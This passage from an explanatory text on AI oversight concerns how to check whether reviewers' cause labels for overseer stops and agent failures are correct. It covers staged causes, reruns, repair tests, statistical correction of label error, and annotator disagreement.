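A vote can still be useful. The 21 model configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026), which label products for online shops, were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any of them did alone. In Kohli's tests, however, the best single model did about as well as the group or better. The votes alone don't show whether the group is better than its best model, so Hossain and colleagues recommend checking them against a small set of examples with known answers, which somebody has to create for cause labels.

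### Staging the cause

One way to check whether labels are correct is to arrange the cause. A colleague on a bicycle could ring a bell behind the delivery robot on a randomly chosen 50 of 100 otherwise identical approaches to a kerb. Suppose the overseer stops the robot on 45 of the approaches with a bell and five of those without. About five of the 45 stops would presumably have happened anyway, so the bell caused about 40. If reviewers label only 30 of the 45 "hidden cue", they must have missed at least about ten.

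Staging a cause, such as ringing a bell, doesn't guarantee that the overseer acted on it, so approaches without staging matter. Staging also tests only causes that somebody thought of, and a staged bell may be easier to notice than a real one.

Zavattari and colleagues at the University of Pisa built a staged test to study needless questions. The agent got a one-line instruction and a list of three items. Each instruction appeared in two versions, with the same words but different items, so that the request was clear in one and ambiguous in the other. The rule-based overseer had access to the right answer, so it didn't have to guess whether a question was needless.

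They then compared the rule's output with the judgments of two people, the paper's first author and an independent annotator, in two studies of 60 episodes each.

| Comparison | Cohen's kappa, study 1 | Cohen's kappa, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and independent annotator | 0.900 | 0.921 |
| Rule and first author | 0.933 | 1.0 |
| The two annotators | 0.967 | Not given |

The paper summarises its validation as a kappa of 0.90 to 0.97, but the upper figure (0.967 before rounding) measures how well the two people agreed with each other, not with the rule.

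The paper also discloses two problems. During the first study, the first author could see episode names that ended in a code for the correct answer, but reports not having noticed. The independent annotator worked from a version with neutral names, so their 0.900 is the better evidence. In the second study, the independent annotator pressed the wrong key three times, and correcting these entries raised kappa from 0.791 to 0.921. Such corrections are legitimate, but if people look for slips only where an annotator disagrees with the rule, every correction will raise the score.

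The results are good evidence that the rule's verdicts matched human judgement on this task. But the task was deliberately simple. Annotators could see everything relevant on the screen and didn't have to infer why a stranger had intervened. The scores therefore better indicate what annotators can achieve with complete information than how they would do on a real intervention log.

### Removing the supposed cause

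Researchers can also test a label by rerunning the situation without the cause it names. For the delivery robot, they could recreate the approach in a simulator at a lower speed, with the bell still ringing, and see whether an overseer stops it. If she does, the label "too fast" is probably wrong.

Zavattari and colleagues did this for the repeated questions mentioned earlier, which occurred in 45% to 67% of episodes across three models. When the software showed the agent its previous question, the repeats fell to zero in the two models they tested this on.

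They also tested whether a model asks needless questions because it misreads clear requests as ambiguous. One pattern in the model's internal activity tracked whether the request was ambiguous, and another tracked whether the model was about to ask. In one model, pushing the first pattern firmly towards "clear" removed at most one of 74 needless questions, while changing the second turned 97% of them into direct actions. A second model gave similar results. The label "misread the request" would therefore have been plausible but wrong for these two models. It might have been right for a third model, whose needless questions did go with greater internal uncertainty.

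A rerun can show that removing something prevents a failure, but the same failure may have a different cause elsewhere. After the software was fixed, one model was trained to copy the overseer's corrections, and the repeated questions returned in 9 to 15 of every 100 episodes. This time the cause was in the model, so using "missing earlier question" as the standing label for repeated questions would mislabel these episodes.

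### Comparing the label with a reason given at the time

For a random tenth of stops, a company could also ask overseers to say one word giving their reason as they press stop. It would remove the word from the recording, have reviewers label those stops as usual, and compare the labels with the overseers' words. If the overseer said "bike" and the reviewers wrote "robot's motion", the reviewers missed the overseer's reason.

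Comparing labels with what overseers said as they intervened is cheaper than staging interventions, and it uses real ones. However, it tests only labels for the overseer's reason. Someone who mistakes a plastic bag for a dog and shouts "dog!" has still given their reason correctly. The sample will probably also lack the most urgent stops, when the overseer had no time to speak, and those may be the ones a safety team cares about most.

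### Trying the repair that the label implies

If a label is useful, the repair it points to should work better than other repairs. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a large scale. Its "interventions" are changes to an agent, such as written instructions, software that reports errors and allows retries, or a different underlying model. No human took over from an agent in the study.

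They labelled 2,225 of 3,939 failed runs with one of eight causes. They fixed these labels before looking at how any repair had turned out, so the results couldn't influence the labelling. Each label implied a repair. For example, a failed tool call implied better error-handling software, and a missing fact implied a stronger model. They then checked how each failed task had gone with each repair.

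Error-handling software helped 9.6 percentage points more than the average of the other repairs with failures labelled as execution errors. A stronger model helped 64.5 points more with missing knowledge and similar failures. Written instructions were supposed to help with failures to follow a procedure, but their advantage there was only 3.8 points and could easily have been chance.

Comparing how the same repair did on failures with different labels is more revealing. The table gives the share of failures that improved for each of the five most common labels in this analysis.

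| Label | Failures | Written instructions | Error-handling software | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution error | 730 | 5.0% | 20.8% | 26.6% |
| Missing fact | 586 | 7.8% | 6.7% | 30.1% |
| Broke a procedure | 209 | 12.4% | 6.7% | 23.1% |
| Declined to answer | 194 | 2.7% | 2.1% | 16.2% |
| Wrong answer format | 163 | 63.0% | 77.3% | 76.7% |

Changing the model helped about as often with execution errors as with missing facts. Its success is therefore weak evidence that "missing fact" was the right label, because a better model helps with almost any failure. Error-handling software helped with execution errors about three times as often as with missing facts or broken procedures, which is better evidence that the "execution error" label was right. But most labels came largely from one or two sets of tasks, and all the "wrong answer format" failures in one set were labelled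 execution errors. The software may therefore have helped partly because it suited certain tasks, whatever the cause of failure.

Another limit is that the 1,714 unlabelled failures weren't a random sample, since 1,300 came from two versions of one question-answering test. Error-handling software rescued 5.4% of them, compared with 16.8% of the labelled failures, so applying results from the labelled failures to all failures would overestimate how much the software helps.

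Jin and colleagues also checked whether the labels were right. An AI assistant relabelled 200 failures without seeing the original labels, and one author reviewed and accepted all of its proposals. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't an independent check. It confirmed 119 of the 120 labels based on a simple rule for wrong answers. For the other 80, which were based on evidence in the logs, agreement on the exact cause was low (kappa 0.33). But where the check could settle on a cause, the old and new labels implied the same kind of repair 81% of the time, so a label can be wrong about the details and still lead an engineer to the right repair.

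One group of real failures closely resembled the silent recording. For 125 failures on a mathematics test, the log held only the final answer. Two language models labelled the causes and agreed on 90.4% of the failures, but kappa was zero because both attributed almost all of them to faulty reasoning. The researchers excluded the whole mathematics test from the analysis of causes.

A repair can also fail when the label is right. Zavattari and colleagues trained five models to copy corrections for needless questions, using labels that were correct by design. One model then asked far fewer needless questions, but it also asked 11 to 14 fewer useful ones out of about 100. Anyone judging a repair should count failures as well as interventions because, as *Physical AI* notes, fewer interventions don't mean a robot has improved if it fails more often.

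### What errors do to the count

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 interventions rest on a hidden cue. The reviewers correctly mark 60 of those 100, but this time they also wrongly mark 90 of the other 900.

| | Marked "hidden cue" | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cue | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No hidden cue | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The reviewers' labels put the share of hidden cues at 15%, although the true share is 10%. A company that knows its reviewers' error rates can correct this. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen described the method for medical screening in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test* (1978). Let $p$ be the share that reviewers mark, $Se$ the share of hidden cues they catch (60%), and $Sp$ the share of other stops they correctly leave unmarked (90%). The true share is

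$$\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.15 + 0.90 - 1}{0.60 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.10.$$

The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the company believed that $Sp$ was 92%, its corrected estimate would be 13.5%, and if it believed 88%, the estimate would be 6.3%. To know $Sp$ to within two percentage points, it would need about 860 stops known to have no hidden cue. It would also need to measure the error rates on stops like those in the log, because using staged bells that were easy to recognise would make it overestimate how many hidden cues the reviewers catch.

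The correction applies only to the total. The company still can't tell which 60 of the 150 marked stops were marked correctly, or which 40 of the other 850 should have been marked.

### What errors do to training

If the company drops the 150 marked stops before training, it loses 90 good corrections, a tenth of those it had. The remaining 850 stops still include 40 misleading corrections, so the misleading share falls from 10% to 4.7%. That may be worthwhile if corrections are plentiful.

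But the 90 may be some of the most valuable corrections in the log. Reviewers are likely to write "hidden cue" when they can't see why the overseer acted, including when the hazard was visible but small or far away. Dropping the 90 would remove the examples from which a robot could learn to notice such hazards.

The company could instead keep every stop and weight it by the chance that it has no hidden cue, which is 60% for marked stops and about 95% for the rest. This keeps all the good corrections in the data, but misleading stops still make up about 8% of the total weight. Asking the overseer about the 150 marked stops would be better than either option, because her answers could identify the 90 good corrections among them.

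The harm from the remaining 40 depends on where they occur and how the training method uses them. If they are scattered over many situations, they may partly cancel out. If most happened on fast approaches to a kerb, RLIF would penalise those approaches. HG-DAgger, which *No Free Checker* describes, copies the human's actions. It also uses the moments of takeover to set how uncertain a robot must be before it raises an alarm. A stop for an unseen cyclist happens when the robot has no reason to be uncertain, so including it would probably make the alarm go off too easily.

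Adjusting statistically for hidden cues keeps all the data, but imperfect labels allow only an imperfect adjustment. In a version of the earlier rush-hour example with ten times as many approaches, the overseer stops the robot exactly when a bell rings, which happens on 300 of 2,000 fast approaches (15%) and 80 of 8,000 slow ones (1%). Reviewers then mark which of all 10,000 approaches had a hidden cue, with the same error rates as before.

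| | Fast approaches stopped | Slow approaches stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Marked "hidden cue" | 180 of 350 (51%) | 48 of 840 (5.7%) |
| Not marked | 120 of 1,650 (7.3%) | 32 of 7,160 (0.4%) |

If the marks were perfect, fast and slow approaches in the same row would have the same rate of stops. With these marks, fast approaches still look far more dangerous in both rows. Averaged over all the approaches, the apparent effect of speed falls only from 14 percentage points to about 11.5. Most of the confounding remains, but a developer who reported adjusting for hidden cues could easily give the impression that it had been removed.

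Few training methods seem to use the reason for an intervention. The Pisa study comes closer than most, because its corrections were for one kind of failure. *Q-OIL* treats human corrections as soft guidance rather than exact targets. This makes clumsy corrections less harmful to training, but the method isn't designed to identify a good correction whose reason the robot couldn't perceive.

### When annotators disagree

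So far each stop has had one label, but annotators may give the same stop different labels. Suppose the robot drifts towards the road while a pedestrian is nearby, and the overseer stops it. Six of ten annotators label the cause "robot's motion" and four label it "visible hazard".

A majority vote records "robot's motion". It takes little effort and works well if the four were just careless. Over 100 such stops, though, the log would show 100 problems with the robot's motion and no hazards, even though 40% of the individual labels recorded a hazard. More elaborate voting rules don't always do better. Hossain and colleagues found that no single rule was best for every pattern of shared errors. When they used 100 trusted examples to choose a rule for each of eight outside datasets, they ended up with a plain majority every time.

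*Adjudication* means settling a disputed label by discussion, vote or a senior annotator. It takes longer, but it can bring in new evidence. For example, an adjudicator might ask the overseer whether she would have stopped the robot on an empty pavement, since that distinguishes the two labels in the delivery robot's codebook. An adjudicator who only watches the same clip again adds just one more opinion, even though it decides the label. The log should keep the original labels, because otherwise nobody can tell that the label was disputed.

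The third option is to keep all ten labels as a distribution, 60% "robot's motion" and 40% "visible hazard". Developers can train a model on this directly. If $q_k$ is the share of annotators who chose cause $k$ and $p_k$ the probability that the model gives it, the usual training loss is

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k,$$

which is lowest when the model also gives 60% and 40%. With the majority label alone, the loss would push the model towards 100% for "robot's motion". Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*, trained image classifiers on the full distribution of people's labels and found that they coped better with unfamiliar images.

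Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that disagreement between annotators should be kept because it often reveals that an example is ambiguous or that categories overlap. They called the belief that every example has one correct label a myth. Barbara Plank similarly argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) that researchers should take this variation into account when they collect data, train models and evaluate them. Their argument applies to cause labels because a stop can have two sufficient triggers, and a split between annotators may be the only sign of this in the log.

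But disagreement often comes from a poor codebook. In the Pisa study, all the remaining disagreements involved questions that offered the user an irrelevant option, a fault that wasn't on the list of failure types. The sensible response was to add it to the list rather than train a model on the split. The ten reviewers may likewise be answering different questions, with six labelling the robot's error and four labelling the trigger. The 60/40 distribution would then reflect how they read the form rather than what caused the stop.

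A team can test whether a disagreement comes from an unclear rule in the codebook or from real ambiguity in the stop by clarifying the rule and asking the same people to label the disputed stops again. If they now agree, the unclear rule caused the disagreement. If they still disagree and both sides can point to evidence in the recording, the disagreement is worth keeping.

Keeping the full distribution of reviewers' labels wouldn't have helped with the stop at the kerb. All ten reviewers wrongly wrote "too fast", so a model trained on the distribution would learn the mistake as confidently as one trained on the majority vote.
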